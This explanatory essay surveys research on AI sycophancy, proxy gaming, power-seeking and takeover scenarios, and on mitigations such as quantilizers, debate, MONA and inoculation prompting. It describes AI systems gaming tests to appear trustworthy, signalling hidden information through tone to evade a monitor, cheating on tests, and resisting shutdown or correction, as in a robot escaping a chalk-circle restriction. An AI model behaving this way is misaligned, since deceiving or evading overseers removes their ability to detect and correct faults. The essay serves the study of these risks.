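A king who doubts one adviser can ask that adviser's rival, but this may not help if both want to please him. *Yes Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2013) shows that competition can itself turn employees into yes men whose decisions agree too much with preconceived notions. An overseer of AI can get a second opinion far more easily than a king, but two models that learned from similar data and ratings may flatter in the same way. Having AI systems criticise one another is a safety method, and how well it works depends partly on how different the systems are.

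The king could also leave the palace and look at the fields. Overseers can likewise check visible results for themselves, as when inspectors telephone crime victims. This is harder when the work is a long proof or a plan whose effects take years to appear. In such cases, even an overseer who is very capable by human standards is like Machiavelli's unwise prince.

Rulers who don't seek the truth sometimes learn it anyway from the consequences of their decisions. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that firms run by yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments face little such pressure. AI companies face competition, and users' reactions after release helped OpenAI recognise its mistake with GPT-4o. But Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the flattering models and were more willing to use them again, so the market may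 reward moderate flattery and punish only the blatant kind.

### Inspection and retraining

Developers can test AI models in ways that no king could test his court. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing only the opinion the user expresses, and the model need not have any memory of the earlier attempts. A courtier would soon recognise Plutarch's test if the king kept repeating it. However, some recent models show signs of recognising tests, so developers may be losing part of this advantage.

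They can also look inside a model. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy in each of their three models, and tried strengthening or weakening it. On a 100-point scale, strengthening the pattern raised one model's sycophancy from 23 to about 50, and weakening it lowered the score to about 17. In another model, strengthening it had almost no effect. The method could help developers find and reduce sycophancy, but it cannot yet remove it dependably.

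Developers can change every copy of a model at once. This makes faults easier to fix, but it also means that one bad update can expose millions of people to flattery on the same day, far more than any courtier could reach.

The GPT-4o case also differed from the king's in who was deceived. The model flattered its users, but OpenAI had the power to withdraw it. The king's advisers flatter the only person who can dismiss them, so he is the person least likely to see a reason to do it. A developer is in a better position as long as it judges its models by more than user satisfaction. It loses much of that advantage if it relies on some AI systems to report on how well others behave, and rewards the ones that report for being convincing.

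## Could this end in a catastrophe that cannot be undone?

OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after completing the release. A catastrophe that nobody can undo would require people to lose the ability to notice faults in AI systems or to fix the ones they notice. *What failure looks like* describes how this could happen gradually, without a surprise attack by a malicious machine. Christiano calls this outcome "going out with a whimper".

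### Going out with a whimper

The scenario has five steps:

1. AI improves people's ability to reach easily measured goals much more than their ability to reach other goals.
2. Companies, governments and police forces hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable proxies.
3. Under this pressure, the proxies come apart from what people want.
4. People repair the damage for a while, but eventually the repairs become too complex for them.
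5. Large attempts to take back control fail, because millions of AI systems are pursuing goals that those attempts would frustrate.

The results of 2026 fit the first step fairly well, since AI made its clearest advances on problems whose answers a computer can check. For the later steps, Christiano offers examples but no data. Companies would at first profit by serving customers, but eventually by manipulating them, capturing regulators and stealing. Laws would at first address real problems, but later it would be easier to make them look successful by telling people convincing stories and weakening their ability to see what is going wrong.

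Societies already use bad proxies and correct them. Neel Nanda gives the example of profit in *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an unfinished overview that he now marks as extremely out of date. Maximising profit is a poor proxy for making society better because it ignores pollution. But governments tax and restrict polluters, so the world is much less polluted than it could be.

Christiano expects similar repairs to work on AI for a time. The repairs become harder as AI systems multiply and affect one another. Ten systems form 45 pairs that might interact, while a thousand form 499,500. At some point, people would need AI to design the repairs, and would judge each one by some measurable result. If the Robocop city let an AI system choose its police force's targets, and judged the choice by how safe residents said they felt, it would have a new proxy with the same weakness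 as the old one.

There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would really be getting richer for a while, so even experts could reasonably disagree about whether the situation was bad. Many people would sense a problem and demand reform, but without a clear idea of what to change. A country that slowed down would also fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

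All this depends on two assumptions that Sam Clarke sets out in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020). The first is that AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy. The second is that developers still can't make powerful systems pursue what people intend instead of what people can measure. If either assumption is false, proxies could still do a lot of harm, but people would be better able to correct it.

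### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer chose. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

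*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), an essay by the pseudonymous Grue_Slinky, uses this story against the idea that people would let proxies run out of control. It argues that people try a powerful new method on everything, but usually notice quickly when it solves the wrong problem. For example, people did not stop caring about love or justice when computers arrived, even though nobody could calculate them.

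Dantzig's computer only made a recommendation, and anyone could see it was absurd. One reader of the essay replied that modern AI systems act with some independence and make subtler mistakes. A better comparison might be a diet that looks sensible and makes Dantzig feel well, but damages his kidneys over twenty years. He would also find the diet harder to give up if the same computer ran the shops, the farms and the hospital that tested his blood.

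Another objection in the critique was that AI was already in wide use at the end of the 2010s, yet there was little sign of the predicted failure. That objection has weakened because models have since learned to flatter users and cheat on tests. Still, developers noticed many of these faults and reduced some of them. Christiano expects this pattern in the early stages, but we would also see it if people were keeping the problem under control, so it does little to settle whether he is right about the later stages.

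Its remaining objection is that ease of measurement is one of many things that affect how well AI learns a task. For example, AI also did better where it had huge amounts of data, and did badly at working out cause and effect. Someone could write a frightening story about either of these. One answer is that developers will probably overcome most such limits as AI improves, whereas training always needs some signal of success. This seems right, but it does not show that the signal must stay as crude as it is now.

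### Pace, comprehensibility and lock-in

According to Nanda, whether people can correct AI as they have corrected other technologies depends on how fast AI changes, how well people understand what it is doing, and how hard a known fault is to fix.

Faster change leaves less time to learn from mistakes and agree on a response. Governments have struggled to regulate drones and social media, which changed more slowly than AI is changing now. But Clarke suggests that people might have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had appeared more quickly. People may similarly ignore early warnings about AI if it develops too slowly, although with very fast development the first serious warning may also be the catastrophe. Clarke tentatively concludes that faster is worse, because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed.

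People act sooner on a danger when the evidence for it is clear. Smoking causes lung cancer, but only in some smokers and after many years, so people took a long time to recognise the danger and discourage smoking. AI systems could cause similarly delayed and scattered harm, and nobody can fully explain how they reach their decisions.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Clarke that AI systems are in one sense easier to understand than people, so replacing a person with an AI system does not necessarily make an institution harder to understand. Another reader, Ofer, objected that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but it is much harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post. Shah expected AI systems to communicate in ordinary language, and today's agents largely do. But AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder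 to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Lock-in can occur even when everyone understands the fault. Fossil fuels do obvious harm, but economies depend on them so heavily that countries struggle to stop using them. Nanda thinks AI could become just as indispensable. He also thinks it highly unclear whether a world with bad proxies would end in an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The world might instead suffer a lot of damage and then recover.

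### How a temporary fault could become permanent

Clarke describes five mechanisms that could make the whimper permanent. One is competition, which can lead everyone to make a choice that leaves them all worse off. Suppose each of 20 countries can gain 5 units of wealth by handing its economy to AI systems with flawed goals, and that each country's decision does 10 units of harm, spread evenly over all 20. A country that goes ahead gains 5 units and bears only 0.5 units of the harm it causes, so it has a reason to go ahead whatever the others do. If all 20 do so, each gains 5 units but loses 10, a net loss of 5.

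Lobbying by those who profit from the flawed systems could also delay a response. Clarke reports that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the United States government in 2019, when regulators were considering new rules. Real uncertainty about whether the systems do more harm than good would add to the delay. People arguing that all is well would have excellent statistics, because the AI systems would be improving those same statistics, while critics might have only a vague sense that something was wrong.

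People could also become dependent on AI. If research showed that electricity would make the distant future worse, countries would probably try to modify their power networks and look for errors in the research, but they would be unlikely to switch the power off. Dependence on AI could be deeper, because people would stop training as doctors, lawyers and managers once machines did those jobs. The AI systems might also resist correction, for instance by dividing their opponents or hiding the damage. How far they could go depends on their abilities. A police system that only tries to minimise complaints by the end of the day has no reason to start a ten-year propaganda campaign, though it might offer better protection to people who stay quiet.

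Shah thought dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect lock-in, and that the other three were less important. Historical examples give some support for each mechanism. Farming spread even though early farmers may have had worse diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers, because farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours. After a few generations, these communities had too many people and too few of the old skills to return to hunting and gathering.

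Clarke's closest comparison is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there. Trade with the British at first made them better off, and a tribe without guns risked destruction by tribes that had them. The British used the land they bought to settle more people and gain more influence. In 1848 they bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. When Māori and British interests diverged, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 the British had much of the control over the country's future.

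These cases show that groups can lose control of their future through a series of choices that each seemed sensible. However, Clarke looked for cases in which the mechanisms had operated, and suggests that somebody should also look for cases in which they had not. For example, nuclear weapons have spread slowly despite strong incentives to acquire them, and countries have destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons under international verification. Clarke considers the historical evidence far from decisive.

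### Does lock-in require AI that seeks power?

One reader of Nanda's overview argued that bad proxies cannot cause a permanent catastrophe unless AI systems also seek power. An economy that cannot function without AI is not stuck with bad AI, as long as people can still find and fix its faults. YouTube's recommendations, for example, began by maximising clicks, and the company later changed them to learn from human feedback as well. This change was apparently much easier than banning social media, which would be extremely hard.

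The reader found that, of Clarke's mechanisms, only resistance by the AI systems would clearly last. Competition between countries and confusion about the facts are serious problems, but there is no obvious reason for them to be much worse in several hundred years than they are today. If companies capture their regulators, the danger comes from the people who control AI. Someone who replied in the same discussion agreed that power-seeking is the main way the problem could become permanent. Without it, they wrote, a poor choice of measures is more like a failing education system, a wasted opportunity rather than an existential catastrophe.

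Suppose people have a 2% chance each year of fixing a bad system. The chance that they still haven't fixed it is 13% after 100 years and 0.2% after 300, so the fault is almost certainly temporary. If the yearly chance instead starts at 2% and halves every ten years, there is about a 67% chance that they will never fix it. A permanent catastrophe therefore requires something that keeps reducing people's ability to correct mistakes.

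Power-seeking AI would prevent recovery because it would adapt to each new attempt to control it. Lost skills and growing complexity might also prevent recovery, but people could relearn the skills, perhaps with help from AI, and could sometimes simplify the systems. The objection therefore seems largely right that permanence depends on power-seeking. But it gives a weaker reason to treat bad proxies and power-seeking as separate problems, because competition can favour systems that gain influence even if nobody intended them to. A company's AI system that misleads customers and regulators may earn more than an honest one, and the company can then afford to run more copies of it.

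YouTube's correction is also a limited example, because the company owned the system, could see what it was doing and was free to change it. The company replaced one proxy with another, which is progress if the new one is better, but someone still has to notice when it fails. Human feedback is also a proxy, and training on it has since taught chatbots to flatter people.

### From a whimper to a bang

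The second part of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that do seek power, which he calls influence-seeking. Training searches through a huge number of possible policies and keeps those that perform well. Once some of these policies understand the world well enough, a power-seeking policy would perform well too, because doing good work would help it gain influence. For example, an AI system that planned to take over a company in ten years would have good reason to do its job well until then.

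Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such policies. Many different goals could lead to power-seeking, while the goal developers intend is a much narrower target. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from power-seeking, and then keep that goal. He finds it very plausible that power-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it is possible, but less likely, that it would appear nearly every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

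Testing can make things worse if it rewards the appearance of good behaviour. Suppose 1% of candidate systems seek power, and developers repeatedly discard those that fail a test of trustworthiness. Well-behaved systems sometimes make innocent mistakes and pass 90% of the time, while power-seeking systems study the test and pass 99% of the time. After 50 rounds, power-seeking systems make up 54% of the remaining candidates. With a better test that they pass only half the time, their share falls to about 0.003% after ten rounds. The outcome therefore depends on whether the developers or the systems understand the test better. *What failure looks like* predicts that developers will eventually need AI to keep up, but this AI could also seek power.

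The whimper makes this more dangerous because institutions that run on misleading measures are slower to notice an AI system gathering influence, and they have already given AI the decisions that a power-seeking system would want. There is also no clear line between a proxy that fails completely and a system that has stopped pursuing it. If the robot police force starts to seize resources and defend itself when the city tries to shut it down, it may be protecting its crime figures or pursuing some other goal. Residents would have trouble telling which, and would be in similar danger either way.

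In Christiano's scenario, power-seeking systems behave well until people could not recover from many of them failing at once. That moment would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems stop working as intended, and the disruption pushes others into conditions their training didn't cover, so they fail too. Human mistakes and panic add to the damage. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". It could also happen quietly, with military leaders issuing an order and finding that it isn't carried out.

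Smaller failures, such as the Hugging Face break-in, might warn people in time. But Christiano worries that if developers are good at stopping minor failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade people to accept expensive precautions. He may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test, because both frequent failures and a lack of them can be taken as evidence for it.

### What would happen to people?

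It is surprisingly unclear how bad the whimper would be. Clarke lists possibilities that range from slow extinction to a world much better than today's. The possibilities in between include a world where people are healthy but spend their lives in addictive virtual realities, and one where they live well but have little say over the future. One participant in the discussion of the 2019 critique imagined this last world, with plenty of love and justice among the people still alive. The same person had described this to about six others interested in AI safety, and none of them had pictured the whimper that way.

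Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, complained in a comment that Christiano's wording misled readers. A Vox article had described the whimper as human irrelevance rather than extinction. Shulman thought readers should understand that AI systems would end up controlling the armed forces, by then made up of machines, and could take everything people owned.

Christiano agreed about the bang. In the whimper, he did not expect killing to be the immediate problem. He thought developers could probably train systems to avoid actions that would look terrible on video, and that the videos would still look fine after people had lost control. The problems would be in facts too complicated for people to follow. But he accepted that a robot takeover would come soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year, because AI would be advancing so quickly. He also conceded that the essay's closing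 picture of the whimper was misleading. It showed human values surviving as one force among many while people spread through the stars.

Shulman thought a world halfway between control and disaster would not last. If AI systems were fairly trustworthy, people would use them to build better ones and to undo earlier damage, such as the manipulation caused by maximising clicks. If they were not, people would lose nearly all control. Another participant pointed out that fairly trustworthy systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to improve AI safety, so using them this way works best if people can check their solutions. Difficulty checking results is also what makes proxies dangerous, though checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

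Donald Hobson was more pessimistic in a reply to Clarke. He argued that pursuing almost any easily measured goal hard enough leads to a world in which people cannot survive, because human survival depends on very specific conditions that no simple measure protects. His argument assumes practically unlimited optimisation. Christiano's median forecast was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe, so his essay describes what he thinks failure would look like, not what he expects to happen.

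### Losing influence without losing control of any machine

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a related argument that does not require individual AI systems to conspire or rebel. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, voting and consumer choice may still exist, but institutions will have less reason to respond to them.

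Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would threaten most of its budget, so it has to listen to workers. If AI replaces most of the workers and the government taxes AI companies instead, a strike by the remaining workers may cost it very little. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such losses of influence reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy, until people have permanently lost their influence.

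This scenario relies less on deception than Christiano's and more on people losing bargaining power. It also partly answers the objection about power-seeking, since people could steadily lose the ability to correct their institutions even if no AI system resisted them. But it needs its own explanation of why people would let this happen. Critics have replied that if AI systems really served their users, people could ask them for a warning and for help protecting their interests. Kulveit responded in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that such answers often just move the hard part of the problem elsewhere.

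A worker with an honest AI adviser would understand the situation much better than the misled king did. But advice would not restore the worker's bargaining power, and a country that understood the danger could still go ahead for fear of falling behind. The outcome would depend heavily on whether people secured legal and political rights over AI's profits while their governments still needed them.

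### A limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues argue that developers should place a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI, because optimising past some unknown point could cause an irreversible loss of control.

They reason that overseers forbid some actions that would raise a system's score, so strong optimisation favours systems that get around the restrictions, perhaps before anyone tries to enforce them. Developers could try to train systems not to resist correction, but that goal is itself hard to define precisely, and training would instil it only approximately. Maier and colleagues propose that developers stop training early, to leave a margin of safety, or limit the size of their models so that optimisation cannot go beyond a certain point.

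One gap in this proposal is that nobody can tell how large a margin to leave without knowing where the breaking point lies. A limit could fall far beyond that point, or so far short of it that people lose great benefits needlessly. Maier and colleagues also acknowledge that the mathematical results behind the argument hold only for particular kinds of error. And some developers have made familiar kinds of cheating much rarer without a complete mathematical definition of cheating.

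Maier and colleagues could still be right that caution is worthwhile, because the possible loss is so much larger than the possible benefit. Suppose another round of optimisation has a 99% chance of producing a benefit of 1 and a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000. The average result is a loss of about 9, so stopping is better even though disaster is unlikely. If the chance of the same loss were one in a million, going ahead would clearly be better. The case for a limit therefore depends on probability estimates that the theory cannot provide. Even with a limit on training, companies and governments would still add optimisation pressure by choosing whichever systems scored best.

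### Extinction-level Goodhart's law

The most extreme claim about proxies is that pursuing virtually any goal to the limit would kill everyone. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". They ask what it would take to find out whether it is true, and take no position themselves.

A typical argument that this could end in an irreversible catastrophe starts from the claim that people cannot specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as happiness, or even being alive, are hard to define in terms of basic physics. An AI system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to take apart its surroundings for resources, even though people depend on those surroundings. People would object, which would give the system a reason to remove them. The argument also holds that restrictions would not stop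 a sufficiently powerful system.

To illustrate the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a powerful robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person outside to act for it, build a second robot that the order does not cover, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers had never thought of. A stronger barrier would rule out some of these methods, but it would still be a physical object that a powerful enough system might break.

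The claim is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only what happens in the limit. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* separates two statements that are easy to confuse. If *G* is a goal and *O* an amount of optimisation, the weak version is

for virtually every *G*, there is some *O* such that pursuing *G* with *O* causes extinction,

and the uniform version is

there is some *O* such that, beyond it, pursuing virtually any *G* causes extinction.

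Suppose the goals form an endless list, and that the first becomes deadly at 10 units of optimisation, the second at 20, the third at 30 and so on. The weak version is true, because every goal eventually becomes deadly, but the uniform version is false, because nearly all the goals are still safe at any given level of optimisation. Developers could then hope to stay safe by choosing goals from further down the list. If the uniform version were true, then beyond some level of optimisation, choosing a goal more carefully would almost never help.

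If the list of goals is finite and a goal that becomes deadly stays deadly, the weak version implies the uniform one. But neither version gives the size of the dangerous amount, which might be far more than anyone could ever build. People can therefore accept the weak version and still think that AI poses little risk of extinction.

Experiments cannot safely settle whether a powerful AI system would cause extinction, because the test itself might cause it. Even gathering indirect evidence may require building more powerful AI. The alternative is a theoretical model, but we can use one to evaluate the argument only if it includes everything the argument relies on.

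| Step in the argument | What a model needs | A model that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values perfectly | Human concerns that are not basic elements of the model | One with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| A wrong goal gives reason to take things apart | Surroundings that the system can change or dismantle | A shooting game with mostly fixed scenery |
| Disruption ends in extinction | An outcome that stands for human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant region without people |
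| Restrictions fail | At least one realistic way around them | A copy of the Earth in the game Minecraft |

The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality, and simple enough for experts to work out the best strategies. It is hard to meet both requirements. The real world meets every condition in the table, but nobody can calculate the best strategy in it. The small grid worlds in which Karwowski and colleagues measured Goodharting can be solved exactly, but nothing in them corresponds to extinction. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

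This is a reason for both sides to be less confident. A toy model in which the AI does no harm is poor evidence of safety if the model leaves out everything the AI might dismantle, and a toy model that ends in disaster may do so only because of its setup. Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question into smaller ones and studying each with a manageable model. For example, researchers can already test whether systems get around restrictions or resist changes to their goals. Such tests could show that a step in the argument fails for the systems tested, but a system that passes might still behave differently once it is powerful enough to succeed.

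## What keeps a proxy from being gamed?

Developers can reduce the risk by improving the measure, optimising it less hard, building systems that treat it as evidence about the goal, helping overseers check the work, or changing what a system learns from a faulty reward. OpenAI also tries to describe in words what it wants from its models. None of these remedies removes the problem completely, and several only replace it with one that is easier to manage.

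### Several measures, and one kept back

A city that judges its robots by recorded crime could also survey victims and count hospital admissions for assault, since the robots can't change either figure by refusing to write reports. Several measures are usually harder to fool than one, but only if they have different weaknesses. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues optimised language models against groups of reward models instead of a single one. This reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the reward models in a group made some of the same mistakes.

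Disagreement between overlapping measures can also serve as a warning, as one reader suggests in the discussion of *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*. The city must then decide whether to optimise the second measure too or reserve it for auditing. In the patrol trials, each plan's score was its true benefit plus luck, and the two had equal variance. Suppose the city has two such scores for each of 1,000 plans, with independent luck in each. The table gives the average results for the winning plan.

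| How the city chooses | True benefit | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the first score | 2.29 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| By the average of both | 2.65 | 3.97 | 3.97 |

If the city chooses a plan by the first score alone, the second score gives an unbiased estimate of that plan's benefit. Using both scores to choose gets the city a better plan, but both then overestimate its benefit. The city has no independent check left to reveal the error, even though nobody tampered with the second score.

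An audit can be gamed even if it never becomes part of the reward. A developer who retrains a model whenever it fails an audit is also selecting for passing the audit. If retraining never fixes the fault, and each faulty version has a 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass. Developers can slow this down by auditing rarely and changing the questions. They can't avoid it entirely, because an audit is only useful if it sometimes affects their decisions.

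An audit can also come too early to catch the harm. In an example from the same discussion, someone asks an AI system for a glass of water. The system distinguishes two kinds of water, ordinary and heavy, and fills the glass with equal amounts of each. The person approves the glass, and the harm appears only months later.

### Less optimisation pressure

Stopping early is the simplest way to reduce optimisation pressure, but a rule that protects every goal that might be the true one often stops too soon. Karwowski and colleagues explain that just past the stopping point, only one of the possible goals would begin to suffer, and most of the others would still gain. Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for straying from the original model worked much like stopping early in their experiments. In theory, the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are extreme enough.

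A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits optimisation pressure in a different way. It takes options that a trusted source might produce, such as plans by human officials, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks one at random from the top tenth, say, instead of taking the highest-ranked one.

Suppose officials are equally likely to write any of 1,000 patrol plans. The score is accurate for 999 of them, and their benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The last plan frightens residents out of calling the police. It has the highest score, but its actual benefit is −1,000.

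| The system picks at random from | Chance of the harmful plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 0.1% | 49 |
| The top 50% | 0.2% | 73 |
| The top 10% | 1% | 84 |
| The top 1% | 10% | −10 |
| The best plan only | 100% | −1,000 |

Choosing from the top tenth makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it was among the officials, so it multiplies the expected harm by at most ten. This holds whatever errors the proxy has, and the city doesn't need to know which plan is harmful. Taking the best of ten answers from a language model gives the same guarantee, since no answer can become more than ten times as likely as before.

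The guarantee depends on the quality of the officials' plans. If the harmful plan were worth −1,000,000, even a random choice among their plans would be a bad bet, and a random choice from the top tenth would be about ten times worse. Small risks also add up. A system that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% risk of picking the harmful plan, has a 63% chance of picking it at least once. A quantilizer will also never find a brilliant plan that no official would have written. The case for quantilizers is mostly theoretical.

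### Systems that doubt their instructions

A system could also treat its reward as evidence of what people want. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues imagine a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot then meets lava, which the reward doesn't mention. An ordinary robot would take the missing penalty literally and drive through. A robot using inverse reward design assumes that the designer chose a reward that worked in the places they had in mind. Those places had no lava, so the reward would have worked there whether lava was harmless or deadly. The robot therefore stays unsure about lava and, if it is cautious, goes around it. The method worked in small simulated worlds.

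Assistance games extend this idea to a continuing relationship. A system tries to help a person whose goals it doesn't fully know, and learns about those goals from what the person says and does. Suppose the robots think a curfew has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to residents and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Imposing it has an expected value of −2. If they ask the city first and it can tell which case is true, the expected value is 6. So the robots have a reason to ask and to accept a refusal.

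If the robots become 95% sure that the curfew is good, imposing it without asking is worth 8.5 and asking first is worth 9.5. They will then skip asking if the delay would reduce that value by more than 1. The city might also give the wrong answer, and robots that expect this have less reason to listen. A very cautious robot, on the other hand, might refuse to move whenever it met anything new. The lava example also depends on the robot recognising lava as new, and a side effect of a policy on complaints is harder to recognise.

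### Better-informed judges

Suppose an AI critic points out flaws in police reports to their inspector, who then approves 20% of the reports on badly handled cases instead of 40%. Handling another 10% of cases properly now raises the share of reports she approves by 7 percentage points instead of 5, so the incentive to do honest work is stronger.

OpenAI researchers trained a critic of this kind for computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that when code contained naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also invented problems, though people working with it invented fewer than it did alone.

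In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues found the opposite when a single model argued for its own answer, which suggests that persuasiveness can help judges when the model has an opponent.

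Debate helps less in other conditions. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat having one adviser argue for an assigned answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, it helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but gave mixed results on other tasks. Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Nobody can check a prediction about what a new policing policy will do over ten years this way. The models in both studies are old, and stronger debaters could make judges either more accurate or easier to fool. The 2026 *TASTE* results are a reason for caution, since even the best AI model was hardly better than chance at judging research proposals.

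An overseer can sometimes spot a bad plan without understanding its details. Another reader of *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* imagines an AI system that has to raise people's happiness scores on an online questionnaire. If the system must explain how its plan would raise the scores, and it says it will hack the questionnaire's server, anyone can see the problem without knowing how the hack works. This depends on the system explaining its plan honestly.

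### Rewarding steps instead of results

Suppose the robots design the city's complaint form, and later receive a reward if complaints are low. In ordinary reinforcement learning, that later reward also strengthens whatever they did earlier, so they may learn to design a confusing form. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this connection. (MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) At each step, the system is trained only on

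*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The robots would earn nothing for a form that reduces complaints in a way the overseer did not foresee. They can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. The overseer does not have to detect any cheating.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for making the tests correct, but not for making them thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which its programs could easily pass. When the model was trained using MONA with the same rewards, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a set of good tests that it never saw.

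In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model avoided the penalty but still scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to signal nationality through tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's thin finances neutrally, but wrote that the same finances needed careful consideration when the applicant was English. When the model was trained with MONA, changing the applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

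Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, so that it favoured mentioning nationality, and the model still left it out. This suggests that the monitor had not taught the model to hide nationality. They think the model already tended not to mention it before this training. They still warn against training on a weak monitor, comparing this to using weak antibiotics, but this experiment is poor evidence for that warning.

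MONA fails if the approval depends on actual results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals came back. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as giving a flattering answer or misleading the overseer about that step. And it rules out good strategies that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have found AlphaGo's move 37, which baffled experts in the program's 2016 match against Lee Sedol and turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

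### Asking for the fault during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the faulty reward or data but changes the instructions given during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programming answers that all cheated by working only for the test shown. During training, they told the model to write code that would pass that test and fail on everything else. They then removed this instruction, hoping the model would not cheat without it.

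After training with two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems correctly than before, even though every training example was a cheat. It had probably still learned useful things from the examples, such as how to write valid code. In other settings, most instructions reduced sycophancy on mathematics questions and rudeness in replies to online posts. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. But small changes in wording mattered a lot. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

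Attempts to repeat MacDiarmid and colleagues' success with inoculation in reinforcement learning have had mixed results. *Shallow Beliefs* reproduced the success with a 70-billion-parameter model and 103 programming problems. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation had misbehaviour scores between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, and models that had instead read in training documents that cheating was acceptable did worse, at 0.37 to 0.55. Golechha and colleagues had earlier found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

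The unwanted behaviour may also be dormant. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code and found that telling an inoculated model it was evil easily brought out wider misbehaviour. Telling it that it wrote secure code also did so to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* reports that even instructions with the opposite meaning can act as triggers if they resemble the one used in training. The effect was weaker, but did not disappear, when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, both of which are probably closer to how companies train models.

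More conventional fixes have the same weakness. In one experiment, a fifth of the recipes in a model's training data were fish dishes containing poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful.

Two follow-up papers describe attempts to reduce these triggers. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a removable addition to the model, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) applies inoculation selectively. Both report progress, but neither reports eliminating the triggers.

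### Intent instead of metrics

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

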